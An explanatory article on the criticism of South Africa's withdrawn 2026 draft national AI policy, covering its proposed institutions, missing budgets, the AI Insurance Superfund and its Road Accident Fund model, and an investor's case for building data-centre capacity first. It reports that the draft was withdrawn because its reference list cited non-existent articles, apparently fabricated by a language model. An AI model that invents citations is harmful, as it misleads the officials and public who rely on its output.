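# Criticism of South Africa's 2026 Draft National AI Policy

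## What the draft policy proposed and why it was withdrawn

The *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) was the South African government's first draft of a national AI policy. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT) wrote the 86-page document and published it on 10 April 2026 in the Government Gazette, the government's official journal. The department's minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it sixteen days later because journalists had found that its reference list cited academic articles that do not exist.

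Criticism of the draft policy began before that scandal. In the two weeks after publication, journalists, lawyers and technology entrepreneurs objected to its long list of new state bodies, its lack of budget figures and its thin enforcement provisions. Others joined them after the withdrawal, and some of these later critics thought the false references were less serious than the policy's other faults.

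### A policy is not a law

A national policy in South Africa has no binding force. Section 85(2)(b) of the Constitution, under which Malatsi published the draft, makes the president and Cabinet responsible for developing and implementing national policy, while Parliament makes statutes. Even a final version of the policy would not have created rules that companies could break or courts could enforce with fines. The law firms Bowmans (2026) and Baker McKenzie (2026) both told businesses this within ten days of publication, though Bowmans still advised companies that build, buy or rely on AI to start reviewing their contracts and risk controls.

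In section 3.3, the DCDT described the draft policy as the foundation for AI regulations and possibly for AI legislation. If a final policy includes a regulator or a fund, officials will later try to set it up and find money for it. Critics therefore read the draft about as closely as they would have read a bill, even though it was not binding.

In *Credibility, Legitimacy and South Africa's AI Policy Moment* (2026), Rachel Adams stresses the difference between a policy and a strategy. In her usage, a strategy sets direction and priorities, while a policy defines rules, allocates authority and provides the basis for regulation and enforcement. Most African governments that have written something on AI have written strategies, and she lists Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and Zimbabwe among the recent examples. By her definition, South Africa had taken on the harder task, though at least one later critic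 thought the DCDT's document contained no policy at all.

### From the 2024 framework to the Gazette

*SA's AI policy moves to comment phase* (Mawson, 2026) traces the draft policy to a discussion document of April 2024, the Draft National AI Plan, and to the National AI Policy Framework of August 2024 (the 2024 framework). The framework drew 32 submissions, and the DCDT based the draft policy on the framework, those submissions and consultations within government. The reference list includes submissions from Microsoft, Huawei, the Banking Association, the state electricity company Eskom, the City of Cape Town, the University of Pretoria's Centre for Child Law and the Information Regulator, which enforces the laws on data protection and access to information. GroundUp's *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight* later asked Malatsi for copies of all 32 submissions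 to see how much companies had influenced the text.

The DCDT also wrote that it had consulted academia, industry, civil society and grassroots movements, but some academics felt left out. Currency's *SA's AI policy needs a reboot* (2026), citing the news site MyBroadband, said these academics included a group of about 70 AI experts who had been working on an AI policy with another department, the Department of Science, Technology and Innovation.

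At the end of February 2026, the DCDT told Parliament that the draft was going through Cabinet and that regulations and guidelines would follow in 2027/28. According to a Baker McKenzie analysis quoted by Mawson, the department had also decided against a single AI regulator and would spread oversight among existing authorities. The draft published six weeks later spreads oversight this way but also includes a new AI Regulatory Authority.

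Cabinet approved the draft for public comment on 25 March. The Gazette notice combines this decision with a special sitting on 1 April. Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, the Minister in the Presidency, announced the approval on 2 April. The government news agency SAnews reported in *Draft AI policy approved for publication for public comment* (2026) that the aim was to spread the benefits and risks of AI evenly "across society and generations". Malatsi signed the notice on 9 April and the Gazette carried it the next day. The public had until 16h00 on 10 June to comment.

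### Six pillars and three priority sectors

The DCDT described its vision as "AI for inclusive economic growth, job creation, cost reduction, and a developing Africa". It named education, healthcare and agriculture as the critical sectors and public administration as the means of reaching them. It grouped its proposals under six pillars.

Under the first pillar, capacity and talent development, the DCDT proposed AI lessons from primary school upwards, retraining for workers in industries such as mining and finance, national data centres, supercomputers that researchers and start-ups could use, and satellite links for places that cable does not reach. Under AI for inclusive growth and job creation, it proposed research centres, an AI Innovation Fund, tax breaks, and legal exemptions that would let the state buy directly from small firms and start-ups. Its proposals for responsible governance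 covered cybersecurity, a code of conduct for AI professionals, and applying the Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA), South Africa's 2013 data protection law, to AI.

The remaining pillars deal more with values. Under the ethical and inclusive AI pillar, the department would sort systems by risk, an approach it took partly from the European Union's AI Act, and would require bias tests and assessments of effects on gender equality and human rights. The cultural preservation and international integration pillar includes real-time translation in all 12 official languages. It also makes ubuntu, a southern African philosophy that stresses interdependence, community and shared responsibility, the guide for AI policy. The human-centred deployment pillar would keep humans in charge of critical decisions, entitle people to understand and challenge automated decisions about them, and bring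 chatbots and predictive tools into government offices.

### The explanatory note

A two-page explanatory note precedes the proposals, and much of the later argument depends on it. In the note, the DCDT called the draft a "work-in-progress" and a "point of departure", and said that a final approach would need extensive consultation with local and international experts. It also said that the wording of various proposals, such as "establish guidelines/standards", was "purposefully open-ended" because industry and specialists should help find the right definitions.

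The draft left many policy choices open, as well as definitions. In section 5 the department described four broad approaches to regulation (put ethics first, regulate flexibly and revise often, put the economy first, follow global standards) and concluded that a combination of all four would be ideal. Later it labelled several proposals "OPTION", including principles-based regulation, a "guardrails" approach and new legislation for some sectors. It recommended partnerships with international cloud providers for computing infrastructure, but directly below set out "a contrary view", that reliance on foreign infrastructure endangers sensitive South African data.

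Schutters (2026), in *Can ubuntu principles reshape South Africa's AI governance landscape?*, saw the open wording as a large loophole that postponed the hard regulatory decisions. The department had a fair answer to part of this criticism. A draft is published for comment so that people can fill its gaps, so the lack of a definition for some term is a weak objection to this one. The note is a much weaker defence where the text is already specific, and the text is most specific about new institutions.

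The note also sets out a three-year schedule. In the first year, 2025/26, the government would finish the policy and publish draft requirements for unacceptable risks. In 2026/27 it would issue guidelines, put requirements for high-risk uses into effect, adopt strategies for individual sectors, and begin to design the new institutions and secure funding for them. Everything else would follow in 2027/28. South Africa's government financial year runs from April to March, so if the schedule uses financial years, the first year had ended ten days before the draft appeared.

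### The seven proposed bodies

Section 4.6 of the draft policy lists the bodies that the government would establish:

- The National AI Commission, or National AI Office, would coordinate the policy and its further development, bring government, industry and civil society together, and monitor progress.
- The AI Ethics Board would enforce ethical governance, in particular on bias, privacy and fairness.
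- The AI Regulatory Authority would monitor compliance, audit AI systems and issue certificates.
- The AI Ombudsperson Office would let people challenge decisions that an AI system had made or shaped, and obtain redress.
- The AI Insurance Superfund would compensate people or organisations for harm from AI where it is hard to say who is liable. Its stated model is the Road Accident Fund, the state fund that compensates victims of road accidents.
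- The National AI Safety Institute would work with similar institutes abroad on the science of AI safety and write guidelines.
- The Integrated AI-Powered Monitoring Centre would track service delivery in every sector of government and society, with the aim of making it more efficient.

The usual count is seven bodies, though section 4.7 adds a National AI Regulatory Forum, in which the DCDT would bring together the Information Regulator, the Competition Commission, the Reserve Bank and several other existing authorities. One of them is the Independent Communications Authority of South Africa (ICASA), which regulates telecommunications, broadcasting and postal services and would also oversee AI in those industries. The same section mentions an "AI Regulatory Council" where section 4.6 has an Authority, without explaining whether they are the same body. McLeod (2026), in *South Africa's draft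 AI policy is a bureaucrat's dream*, pointed out on the day of publication that the department had attached no budget figure to any of the seven.

### The withdrawal

On Saturday 25 April, News24's *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) reported that at least six of the draft's 67 references were fictitious. The most likely source was a large language model, an AI system that generates text by predicting what comes next and can therefore produce convincing citations to works that do not exist. The DCDT at first played the matter down, telling News24 that it was looking into "minor referencing discrepancies" that it believed did not affect the policy's substance or direction.

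The Citizen's *Minister Malatsi takes the heat after reports of using fake, made-up research* reported that Malatsi said on X that Saturday that he had asked the department's director-general to investigate and to act against anyone responsible. Malatsi belongs to the Democratic Alliance (DA), which has governed since 2024 in a coalition with its longtime rival, the African National Congress (ANC). Khusela Diko, the ANC politician who chairs Parliament's communications committee, demanded that he scrap the document, have it properly reviewed without ChatGPT, and republish it only once he could vouch for it. TechCentral reported a similar demand from Phumzile van Damme, a former DA shadow minister of communications who left the party in 2021. She rejected blaming a junior official because, she said, both the department and the ministry had failed to check the text. Dean Macpherson, a fellow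 DA minister, called Diko's intervention grandstanding.

Malatsi had withdrawn the draft by Sunday evening. His statement, which SAnews carried almost in full in *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), said that internal inquiries had confirmed that the draft cited fictitious sources. He said the failure had compromised the draft's integrity and credibility and was "not a mere technical issue", which came close to directly contradicting what his department had told News24. The "most plausible explanation", he wrote, was that AI-generated citations had gone into the document without proper verification. He said the lapse proved the need for human oversight of AI, and he promised "consequence management", the South African civil service's phrase for holding staff to account, for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance.

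This was an informed guess about the citations only. Malatsi did not say which tool was used or whether AI had written any of the policy itself, although News24 had asked the department about the latter. He also gave no date for a new version, according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). Suspensions and plans for a redraft came later.

The withdrawal had no legal effect because the draft had never been binding, but it ended the comment period 45 days early. In *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* (2026), the law firm Fasken reminded companies that POPIA still applied to AI tools and that the 2024 framework remained in place. The firm expected the next draft to build on that framework and take much the same direction. If that is right, most objections to the substance of the withdrawn text will also apply to the next draft.

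### Who criticised the draft, and when

Some of the criticism came before the scandal, so it could not have been prompted by it. McLeod wrote on 10 April. *Speak now or forever hold your peace* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Werksmans, appeared on the news site Polity on 13 April. The next day, Schutters quoted objections from Kaveer Beharee, a former journalist who founded the company Ubiquity AI. In the week before the withdrawal, TechCentral published an open letter to Malatsi from Stafford Masie, an investor in technology and in energy infrastructure for data centres.

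Later writers were responding to a draft that was already disgraced, and their tone reflects this. *The AI policy that AI broke* (Ndlovu, 2026) compared the affair with similar ones in American courtrooms and Australian government reports. Nathan-Ross Adams, founder of the firm ITLawCo, wrote *SA's withdrawn AI policy had a State Capture design flaw* (2026), using the South African term for the takeover of public institutions by private interests. In early May, Business Day published the editorial *AI policy needs human oversight* (2026), and Phillip de Wet wrote a scathing column for ITWeb. ITWeb's sister title, Brainstorm, mocked the draft in *We have bigger problems than a bad AI draft*. Two later commentators were friendlier. Rachel Adams defended the policy's legitimacy, and Dirk Brand, a legal consultant and part-time lecturer at Stellenbosch University, told Tim Cohen of Currency that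 its substance was "quite balanced".

| Before or after withdrawal | Date (2026) | Author and outlet | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 April | McLeod, TechCentral | Seven new bodies and no budget figures |
| Before | 13 April | Werksmans, Polity | Gaps and contradictions on data protection |
| Before | 14 April | Beharee, quoted by Schutters, Daily Maverick | Without credible enforcement the policy is "theatre" |
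| Before | Week before 26 April | Masie, TechCentral | Build computing capacity and an industry before regulating them |
| After | 28 April | Ndlovu, TechCentral | A redraft should rest on practical experience |
| After | 29 April | Nathan-Ross Adams, Daily Maverick | Weak rules on procurement and oversight invite state capture |
| After | 30 April | Brand, interviewed by Cohen, Currency | Correct the draft and reissue it, with fewer institutions |
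| After | 4 May | De Wet, ITWeb | The draft contains no policy, and Zimbabwe did better |
| After | 4 May | Editorial, Business Day | The redraft needs a human touch |
| After | Late April or later | Rachel Adams, Substack | The references hurt the policy's credibility but not its legitimacy |
| After | Late April or later | Opinion piece, GroundUp | Nothing on specific harms or on jurisdiction over global technology firms |
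| After | Late April or later | Brainstorm | AI probably wrote most of the text |

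## The view that the draft created too many government bodies

In an article of 10 April for the technology news site TechCentral, Duncan McLeod wrote that the seven new bodies raised "obvious questions about capacity and funding", because the government already struggled to resource its existing institutions. The headline called the draft "a bureaucrat's dream". Only a few sentences of the article criticise the new bodies. Most of it reports the proposals, the regulatory options and the deadline for comment, and McLeod credits the government with being candid that the document was unfinished.

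Other critics took up the complaint. Stafford Masie wanted a single office, Dirk Brand wanted to merge some of the bodies, and Phillip de Wet listed the bodies in a column. McLeod himself proposed no alternative and did not argue that any particular body was unnecessary.

### Counting the bodies

The seven bodies McLeod counts are those listed in section 4.6 of the draft, and The Citizen's *SA Draft AI Policy unveils superfund and sweeping oversight framework* (2026) gives the same list. The count could also be six, without the monitoring centre, which would not regulate AI.

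Neither number fits the rest of the document. In section 4.2, on the policy's objectives, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies named only three new bodies: the Ethics Board, the Commission and the Regulatory Authority. In section 4.7 it again named three, but replaced the Authority with an unexplained AI Regulatory Council, and then added the Regulatory Forum. In section 9.4.2 it proposed an "independent oversight body" to certify high-stakes AI systems, although the Authority was already responsible for issuing certificates. The total can be anywhere from three to ten, depending on which of these bodies are duplicates. This excludes a possible professional body for AI practitioners, which the department raised only as a question.

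The count also depends on a bracketed note that McLeod did not mention. In its entry for the Commission, the DCDT said the Commission's office could house some of the other institutions "through various arrangements", without specifying which ones. The least expensive arrangement would be one office containing an ethics committee, a complaints desk and a safety unit. This would be much smaller than seven organisations with their own boards and chief executives, so "seven new bodies" is the upper end of what section 4.6 would require.

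Sharing an office would be awkward for some of the seven bodies, though. The Commission would coordinate the rollout of AI, including in government, while the ombudsperson would hear complaints from people harmed by AI-driven decisions. Some of those complaints would presumably concern systems that the Commission had promoted. The DCDT also described the Ethics Board as independent, but this is harder to believe when the board is a committee inside the office it is supposed to check. Sharing an office would save money but make the bodies somewhat less independent, and the DCDT did not discuss this trade-off.

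The DCDT had not settled the legal form of the bodies either. The Commission and the Ethics Board might each become a public entity under Schedule 3 of South Africa's public finance law, or a more independent non-profit company with partial public funding. The DCDT used the same sentence to describe these options for both bodies, so the Commission's entry refers to a "Board" that appears nowhere else in that entry. It suggested no legal form for the other five bodies.

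The overlap between the bodies is a bigger problem than their number. The Ethics Board would enforce ethical rules on bias and fairness, and the Regulatory Authority would audit AI systems for fairness. The Authority would also monitor compliance, as would the DCDT under section 4.5. The DCDT described the monitoring centre as a "central nerve-centre" in one section and gave the Commission nearly the same title in another. A bank facing complaints about a biased credit-scoring system could not tell from the draft whether the Board or the Authority would investigate, or whether the ombudsperson would have to rule first. Merging the bodies would remove some of this confusion.

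### The missing budget and the timetable

McLeod was right that the seven bodies had no budget. In section 4.4, on resources, the DCDT promised funding for data centres, supercomputers, start-ups and research grants, as well as tax breaks and subsidies for private companies, but did not mention the new institutions. In the conclusion it required every sector of the economy to attach "a linked budget" to its AI targets, a stricter standard than it applied to its own proposals. The only sum of money in the draft's 86 pages is a forecast that AI will contribute about US$19.9 trillion to the world economy by 2030.

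The draft should have included at least rough cost estimates, since people invited to comment on an ombudsperson or a safety institute would reasonably want to know whether it might cost ten million rand a year or a billion. The DCDT could fairly reply that nobody can give precise figures for an institution before deciding whether it will be a separate organisation or a unit in another body's office.

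The DCDT addressed the question of money in its timetable, which left both the design and the funding of the institutions to the second year, 2026/27. McLeod took the timetable's years to be financial years and called the first, 2025/26, the "current" one. That financial year had just ended, but the mistake was easy to make because the DCDT had listed tasks still to be done in it.

Those tasks included finishing the policy, so it was already overdue when the public first saw a draft. The title page is dated March 2026, which means the schedule was unworkable by the time the department completed the text. Presumably the schedule's dates came from an earlier plan and nobody updated them.

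The mistake pushes the first year's work into the second. During 2026/27 the government would have had to read the public comments and finish the policy as well as do the work already planned for that year. The planned work included putting requirements for high-risk uses of AI into effect, when the government would only just have begun designing the institutions meant to monitor compliance. Existing regulators might have monitored it in the meantime, but the timetable doesn't assign them that task.

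It is also unclear where money could have come from in 2026/27. South Africa's finance minister normally presents the budget in February, so the main allocations for that year came before the draft. Without a mid-year adjustment, "secure funding" could realistically have meant only a promise of money for 2027/28, the timetable's last year.

### The AI Insurance Superfund

McLeod called the AI Insurance Superfund perhaps the most unusual of the seven bodies, and The Citizen called it the policy's centrepiece. The DCDT described it in only two sentences, repeated them almost word for word elsewhere in the draft, and mentioned the fund briefly in two other places. But it is the only body whose main job would be to pay out money, and its eventual cost is the hardest to predict.

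The DCDT proposed the Superfund to address a real problem, which is that people harmed by AI may be unable to win compensation. A claimant must normally show who caused the harm, and often also that this person or company was at fault. With AI that can be very difficult. Suppose a clinic uses a diagnostic program that misses a tumour. A foreign company trained the underlying model, a local firm adapted it, the clinic bought it, and a doctor accepted the result. Each can blame another, and possibly none of them can explain why the program gave the answer it did. The patient may have a serious injury and nobody to sue with any prospect of winning.

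The Citizen argued for a compensation fund on the grounds that AI will cause harm and someone has to pay for it. A fund could compensate an injured patient without years of litigation against an overseas company, and it could spread the cost across everyone who benefits from the technology. The Road Accident Fund is a precedent, as it can compensate victims of hit-and-run accidents even when the driver has not been traced.

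The DCDT's two sentences do not make clear whether the Superfund would pay the victim in either of The Citizen's examples. In one, an algorithm unfairly denies someone a loan. The lender is known and the victim can complain to it, so liability may not be especially hard to determine. In the other, a deepfake ruins someone's reputation. Whoever made the deepfake is plainly responsible, but may be impossible to find.

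They also do not settle who would pay into the fund. The government could charge AI developers, the companies that use their systems, the public through a levy, or taxpayers. Charging developers according to the risk of their products would give them a reason to make those products safer, which relying on taxpayers would not.

Eligibility is just as unclear. The DCDT wrote that the fund would compensate "individuals or entities", so a company that lost money on a bad AI forecast might claim alongside an injured patient. The draft does not list the harms that would qualify, set a standard of proof, or cap individual or total payments. It also does not specify whether victims would have to sue first, whether the fund could recover its money from a company that later turned out to be responsible, or whether companies would gain any protection from lawsuits.

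The number of claims on the Superfund would also depend on another part of the draft, in which the DCDT wanted organisations that deploy AI to name an official or entity accountable for its results. If that rule worked, fewer victims would face unclear liability and the fund could be small. Otherwise, the fund could become the usual way of paying for harm from AI. The DCDT made no estimate for either case.

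This might have been acceptable as a first idea for public discussion in a draft with deliberately open wording. However, the DCDT had been specific about one aspect of the Superfund, the model.

### The Road Accident Fund's record

The Road Accident Fund (RAF) is funded mainly by a levy that motorists pay on each litre of fuel. According to National Treasury figures for 2025/26, it received 46.8 billion rand, 99.4 per cent of it from tax receipts, and spent 47.9 billion rand. It ran a deficit of about 1.2 billion rand, although its approved budget had projected a surplus of 0.9 billion rand. The previous year's deficit was 2.3 billion rand. TownPress reported that the Auditor-General's office had raised concerns about the fund's solvency and its ability to settle outstanding claims.

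Deficits of that size are small beside the fund's income, but its liabilities are large. *Budget 2026 cushions taxpayers before the polls* (2026), a response to the budget by the campaign group Organisation Undoing Tax Abuse (OUTA), puts the fund's long-term provisions at R387.4 billion and forecasts that they will reach R426.2 billion by 2028/29. These provisions are mostly the amount the fund expects to pay on accident claims, and they equal about eight years of its income.

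A statement from the Parliament of South Africa gave a much lower figure for the liabilities, nearly R100 billion. Songezo Zibi, who chairs Parliament's public accounts committee, told Daily Maverick that the total was above R400 billion, while the fund put its immediate liability at about R100 billion.

An accounting dispute explains much of the confusion. The RAF changed how it recorded outstanding claims, and Cape Times' *Road Accident Fund on the brink of financial implosion* (2025) reported that auditors found its financial statements did not fairly present its position. The political party ActionSA estimates that the change removed R303 billion of liabilities to claimants from the fund's accounts. The fund took the Auditor-General to court over the matter. It has since withdrawn the case, and its board has decided to return to the standard used by the rest of the government, according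 to an October 2026 parliamentary statement published in allAfrica's *Liquidity Challenges Facing the Road Accident Fund Concern the Portfolio Committee* (2026). The larger figures are therefore the better guide to what the fund will eventually owe.

The backlog was over 440,000 claims at the end of March 2025, GroundUp reported, and Zibi said that some were more than a decade old. Between April and June 2026 the fund paid R8.9 billion on 80,665 claims, 54 per cent more than in the same quarter of the previous year, according to Moonstone's *RAF pays R8.9bn in quarter, but payment queue grows*. But it received R12.57 billion in new payment requests in those three months, and the amount waiting for payment rose from R18.56 billion to R22.18 billion.

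The RAF's finances weaken the case for a new fund, but the comparison has a more basic flaw. The RAF must determine who was responsible for an accident before it pays. Barbara Creecy, the transport minister, told Parliament in October that this leads to costly litigation, and Zibi said that legal fees per claim had quadrupled. The DCDT chose the RAF as its model even though the Superfund was meant for cases in which liability is hard to establish. If the Superfund copied the RAF closely, it would have to establish liability in those cases before paying.

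A Superfund would have to pay without proof of fault, which is what Creecy now wants the RAF to do. The Mercury's *Transport minister proposes new funding model for Road Accident Fund* (2026) reported in May that Creecy's department was reviewing a bill to create a no-fault system with standardised compensation for injuries, and was researching a mixture of public and private funding. The deputy minister, Mkhuleko Hlengwa, said that "the current model is not financially sustainable". In October Creecy ruled out extra government money, rejected the fund's proposal to raise the levy to R3 a litre and called for a clear schedule of benefits, according to allAfrica's *Road Accident Fund to Receive No Additional Govt Funding* (2026). She is trying to settle who pays, who qualifies and how much they get for road accidents, all of which the DCDT left open for AI. If the DCDT keeps the Superfund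 in its next draft, the transport ministry's plans would be a better model than the current RAF.

An AI fund might not run up debts like the RAF's. Road accidents injure very many people in South Africa, while AI harms with unclear liability may be rare, and the DCDT gave no figures for them. Some of the RAF's trouble also comes from management problems that a better-run fund could avoid. Parliament's inquiry heard allegations of fraud involving law firms, and found that the fund had kept large numbers of suspended employees on full pay for long periods.

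The RAF is easier to fund than the Superfund would be, though. Its fuel levy is simple to collect at the petrol pump and brings in more when people drive more. AI has no similar collection point, because many people use it for free and South African companies often buy it from suppliers abroad.

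## The view that South Africa should build an AI industry before regulating it

Like McLeod, Stafford Masie objected to the seven new bodies, but his main complaint was the order in which the government planned to act. TechCentral published his open letter to Malatsi, *South Africa's AI moment is now – and we risk blowing it*, on 16 April. In it he argued that South Africa has hardly any AI industry to govern, and that the government should first help create one with computing power, electricity and incentives for investors.

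### Masie's argument

Masie began by writing that more than 12 million South Africans are without work and that AI is already eliminating jobs around the world in retail, logistics, call centres and basic manufacturing. He thought retraining, the draft's remedy, would prepare people for jobs that might no longer exist. He argued that South Africa should instead become a place where companies build and run AI, so that it gains some of the new jobs as well as losing old ones.

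He then drew on his experience of investing millions of rand in South African AI start-ups over the previous decade, with two successful exits and three failures. He blamed the failures on expensive computing power, unreliable electricity, a shortage of venture capital, and regulation that ignored these problems. He had watched start-ups struggle because they couldn't afford time on GPUs, the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. Some founders had moved to the Netherlands, the United Arab Emirates, the United States or Rwanda, which he said offered computing credits and co-investment.

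He concluded from this that the draft "regulates a vacuum". He argued that new rules would add to the costs of an industry that barely exists, while the government offered nothing concrete to help it grow.

For years South Africa had too little electricity, and Eskom rationed it through scheduled power cuts, known as load shedding. The country now has more generating capacity than it needs. In his letter, Masie urged it to attract some of the investment planned for data centres in the United States before Eskom's coal stations age and the surplus disappears. By his figures, shortages of grid capacity and equipment threaten to delay or cancel between 30 and 50 per cent of the US data centres planned for 2026. He warned that countries that spend the next 24 months designing ethics boards will find that the race is over.

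Masie was inconsistent about when regulation should come. In one passage he wrote that governance should come "second – or in parallel", but near the end he put it third, after infrastructure and incentives. If he would accept governance in parallel, he and the government disagreed mainly about emphasis and money, a much smaller dispute than his letter's tone suggests.

### What he recommended, and what he stood to gain

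Masie ended with seven recommendations:

1. Declare AI infrastructure a national priority, with targets for computing power and for the megawatts reserved for data centres.
2. Publish a plan within a year for supplying data centres with electricity, covering on-site generation and "wheeling", which means sending privately generated power over the public grid.
3. Draft specific incentives within 12 months, including research tax credits, computing subsidies and special economic zones for data centres.
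4. Replace the seven bodies with one National AI Office, which would report to the minister and have its own protected budget.
5. Start an emergency programme to keep skilled people in the country and bring emigrants back.
6. Subsidise South African organisations that run open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, on local hardware.
7. Set numerical targets, for example for start-ups supported and data centre capacity online.

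He also praised parts of the draft. He wanted to keep the working groups for individual sectors, the collection of African data and the plan to preserve indigenous languages. He thought ubuntu could make AI governance more humane if the government took it seriously, and he welcomed the admission that the document was unfinished.

Masie's single office resembles the draft's proposed Commission, which had "National AI Office" as an alternative name and could have housed some of the other bodies. His version would also employ people who had "built and shipped AI products". He did not explain who would audit AI systems or hear complaints. An office that recruits from the industry and answers to a minister trying to attract more of it would be badly placed to do either.

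Masie disclosed that he invests in start-ups and in large-scale energy infrastructure for data centres, so he could profit from both the incentives and the electricity plan. Few people have his first-hand experience of grid connections, municipal supply agreements and start-up finance, which gives his account some value. But that experience covers a handful of companies that he did not name, and an investor has an obvious reason to blame a failed start-up on the country instead of the product.

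### What the draft offered the industry

One of Masie's criticisms is wrong. He wrote that the draft did not discuss reforming exchange controls, which restrict moving money and assets out of South Africa and can make it harder for a start-up to raise capital abroad. But in section 9.2.1.1, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies proposed reviewing these controls to encourage "the export of IP and the repatriation of funds". The proposal is easy to miss because it is a single sentence in an entry about research centres, and it commits the government only to a review.

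He was more accurate in writing that the draft had no programme of computing credits. In section 9.2.1, the DCDT wrote that start-ups and small firms must receive grants, compute credits and access to important datasets. However, it set no amount or conditions for the credits and left them out of the list of interventions that follows.

Masie's proposals on skilled workers overlap heavily with the DCDT's draft, which already included competitive research grants, priority access to supercomputers for education and research, and programmes to draw on the skills of South Africans abroad. He mainly added urgency and a proposal for easier visas for those who return.

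He was right on several other points. The DCDT did not mention special economic zones or wheeling, and it gave no ratios for matching private investment with public money. It promised "quantifiable adoption targets" without supplying any.

Masie also complained that energy, which he called "the issue", got a single bullet point. In it, the DCDT promised to secure electricity and water for computing and to give local data centres "favourable terms", without specifying the terms. One page earlier, it had recommended using computing capacity abroad, partly to reduce the strain on local infrastructure. These proposals are in tension. The DCDT seems to have still thought of electricity as scarce, a view Masie considered years out of date.

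### Whether South Africa has electricity to spare

Eskom's data mostly support Masie. He wrote that the country had gone more than 300 days without load shedding, and Eskom (2026) counted 329 days by 10 April. He also wrote that Eskom had entered the year with 4.4 gigawatts more available capacity than a year earlier, which matches the figure in Eskom's *South Africa returns to work* (2026).

Masie probably understated how far supply exceeded demand. He put peak demand in March at about 26.5GW and said available capacity regularly exceeded 28GW. Eskom's *Improved generation performance strengthens grid stability* (2026) forecast an evening peak of 23.1GW on 23 March, with 28.6GW available. A week later Eskom forecast 23.8GW, with 28.5GW available. Masie may have used a different measure of demand. The *Weekly System Status Report 2026 w16* (2026) from NTCSA, the grid operator, shows demand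 of 26.2GW on 13 April after subtracting renewable generation, but 30.0GW of available supply. On either measure, the margin was well above the 1.5GW or so that his numbers imply.

His figure for cold reserve is less reliable. Cold reserve is usable capacity that Eskom has switched off because nobody needs the power. Masie put it at nearly 4GW. It was 5.9GW in mid-March, according to The Citizen's *Eskom celebrates more than 300 days of no load shedding* (2026). Eskom reported 4.7GW in its statement of 3 April, 2.1GW a week later, six days before his letter appeared, and 1.5GW by the start of May. Even 1.5GW could run about 30 data centres of 50 megawatts, the size in Masie's example, though Eskom needs to keep some spare capacity for breakdowns.

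So the surplus was real in 2026, but it is less clear that it makes South Africa attractive to data centres, because part of it comes from factory closures. Masie said that rooftop solar panels and companies generating their own power had also reduced demand. Press Portal's *Eskom Reports Lower April Energy Availability Amid Increased Planned Maintenance* (2026) lists the tyre maker Bridgestone and several makers of car parts among the energy-intensive firms that have closed since 2024, and attributes the closure of ferroalloy smelters to uncompetitive electricity prices. Official statistics in Bizcommunity's *A year without loadshedding* (2026) show that electricity generation in March was 6.9 per cent lower than a year before. A data centre would face high prices too, unless the government gave it a discount. High prices might deter investors in AI data centres less than investors in smelters,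 because the chips are so expensive that electricity is a smaller share of a data centre's costs.

Timing is a bigger problem. Eskom's *Winter outlook for power grid again predicts no loadshedding* (2026), published six days after Masie's letter, projects a surplus of about 6GW at peak times through the winter. It also describes a "critical risk" to supply in 2029 and 2030 if new power stations are late. Eskom plans to shut down or convert five old coal stations, and only about half of the renewable projects that have won contracts and grid access since 2019 have been built. This supports Masie's claim that the surplus may not last. But a large data centre takes years to plan and build and then needs power for decades. One the government approved in 2026 could open just as shortages returned. Although a temporary surplus is a good reason to sell more electricity now, it is a weaker reason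 to take on customers who will still need it in 2040.

National capacity also does not guarantee supply in any particular place. Eskom still cuts power to some neighbourhoods, a practice it calls load reduction, because illegal connections and meter tampering overload local equipment. Its programme to end these cuts by 2027 covers about 1.69 million customers. In March, a parliamentary committee warned that the cuts made it difficult to fully celebrate the end of load shedding (Parliament of South Africa, 2026).

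The government has since moved towards Masie's position on data centres. In November President Cyril Ramaphosa offered the sites of ageing power stations to Silicon Valley companies, according to TechCentral's *Ramaphosa pitches ageing power stations as AI data centre sites* (2026). *South Africa is data centre country, whether we like it or not* (Schutters, 2026) reported that Eskom's chair, Mteto Nyati, called data centres "a great opportunity for Africa" the same month. Eskom may sell them less electricity than it hopes, though. *Why the AI gold rush may be smaller than Eskom hopes* (McLeod, 2026) reported that the country's biggest data centre operator expects renewables to cover more than half of its consumption by the end of 2027.

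Masie's argument also does not show that data centres would help start-ups. If Microsoft or Amazon built a data centre near Johannesburg, the company could rent out the capacity at the same price as anywhere else, or use it for customers in Europe. Start-ups would get cheaper computing only if the government subsidised it or made it a condition of the deal. Data centres also employ few people once they are running, so by themselves they would do little to reduce the unemployment Masie described at the start of his letter.

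### Procurement and support for local firms

Joshua Harvey, chief executive of Specno, which helps build tech start-ups, wanted the government to support local firms by buying from them. He told Schutters that the draft took a sensible "middle of the road" approach, but that "modernisation without procurement reform is just a document". He said state tenders shut out small AI companies in favour of large ones. He suggested that departments describe a problem, such as long queues at Home Affairs, and invite solutions, instead of issuing a 60-page technical specification.

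The DCDT had partly addressed Harvey's concerns by proposing exemptions for buying directly from small firms and start-ups. These would make it easier for the companies he had in mind to win contracts, but would not change how officials write tenders for everyone else. Buying without competition also makes favouritism easier, a risk that Harvey's problem-based tenders would largely avoid.

Harvey also wanted a National Data Trust to give local researchers anonymised public data. He said South African developers cannot easily get government data, so they rely on datasets from richer countries and import the biases in them. The DCDT's proposal to treat non-private data as a public good has much the same aim but does not include an institution to carry it out.

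The law firm DLA Piper made a broader version of the complaint in *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The firm wrote that the draft treated AI mainly as "a technology to be governed" and gave developers little guidance on how the state would support work on models, computing and infrastructure. This fairly describes the draft's overall balance, although one of its six pillars is about growth and jobs.

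DLA Piper, however, described the industry differently from Masie. Citing research for the African Union, the firm wrote that South Africa has more organisations involved in AI innovation than any other African country, and that its companies already build large language models and compete abroad. If so, South Africa already has an AI industry. DLA Piper also thought that limited supplies of electricity and water might hold AI back. Yet it called a framework with a commission, an ethics board, a regulator and an ombudsperson sensible in principle, which suggests that a critic can want more support for industry without wanting regulation to wait.

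### Fourie's case for using AI first

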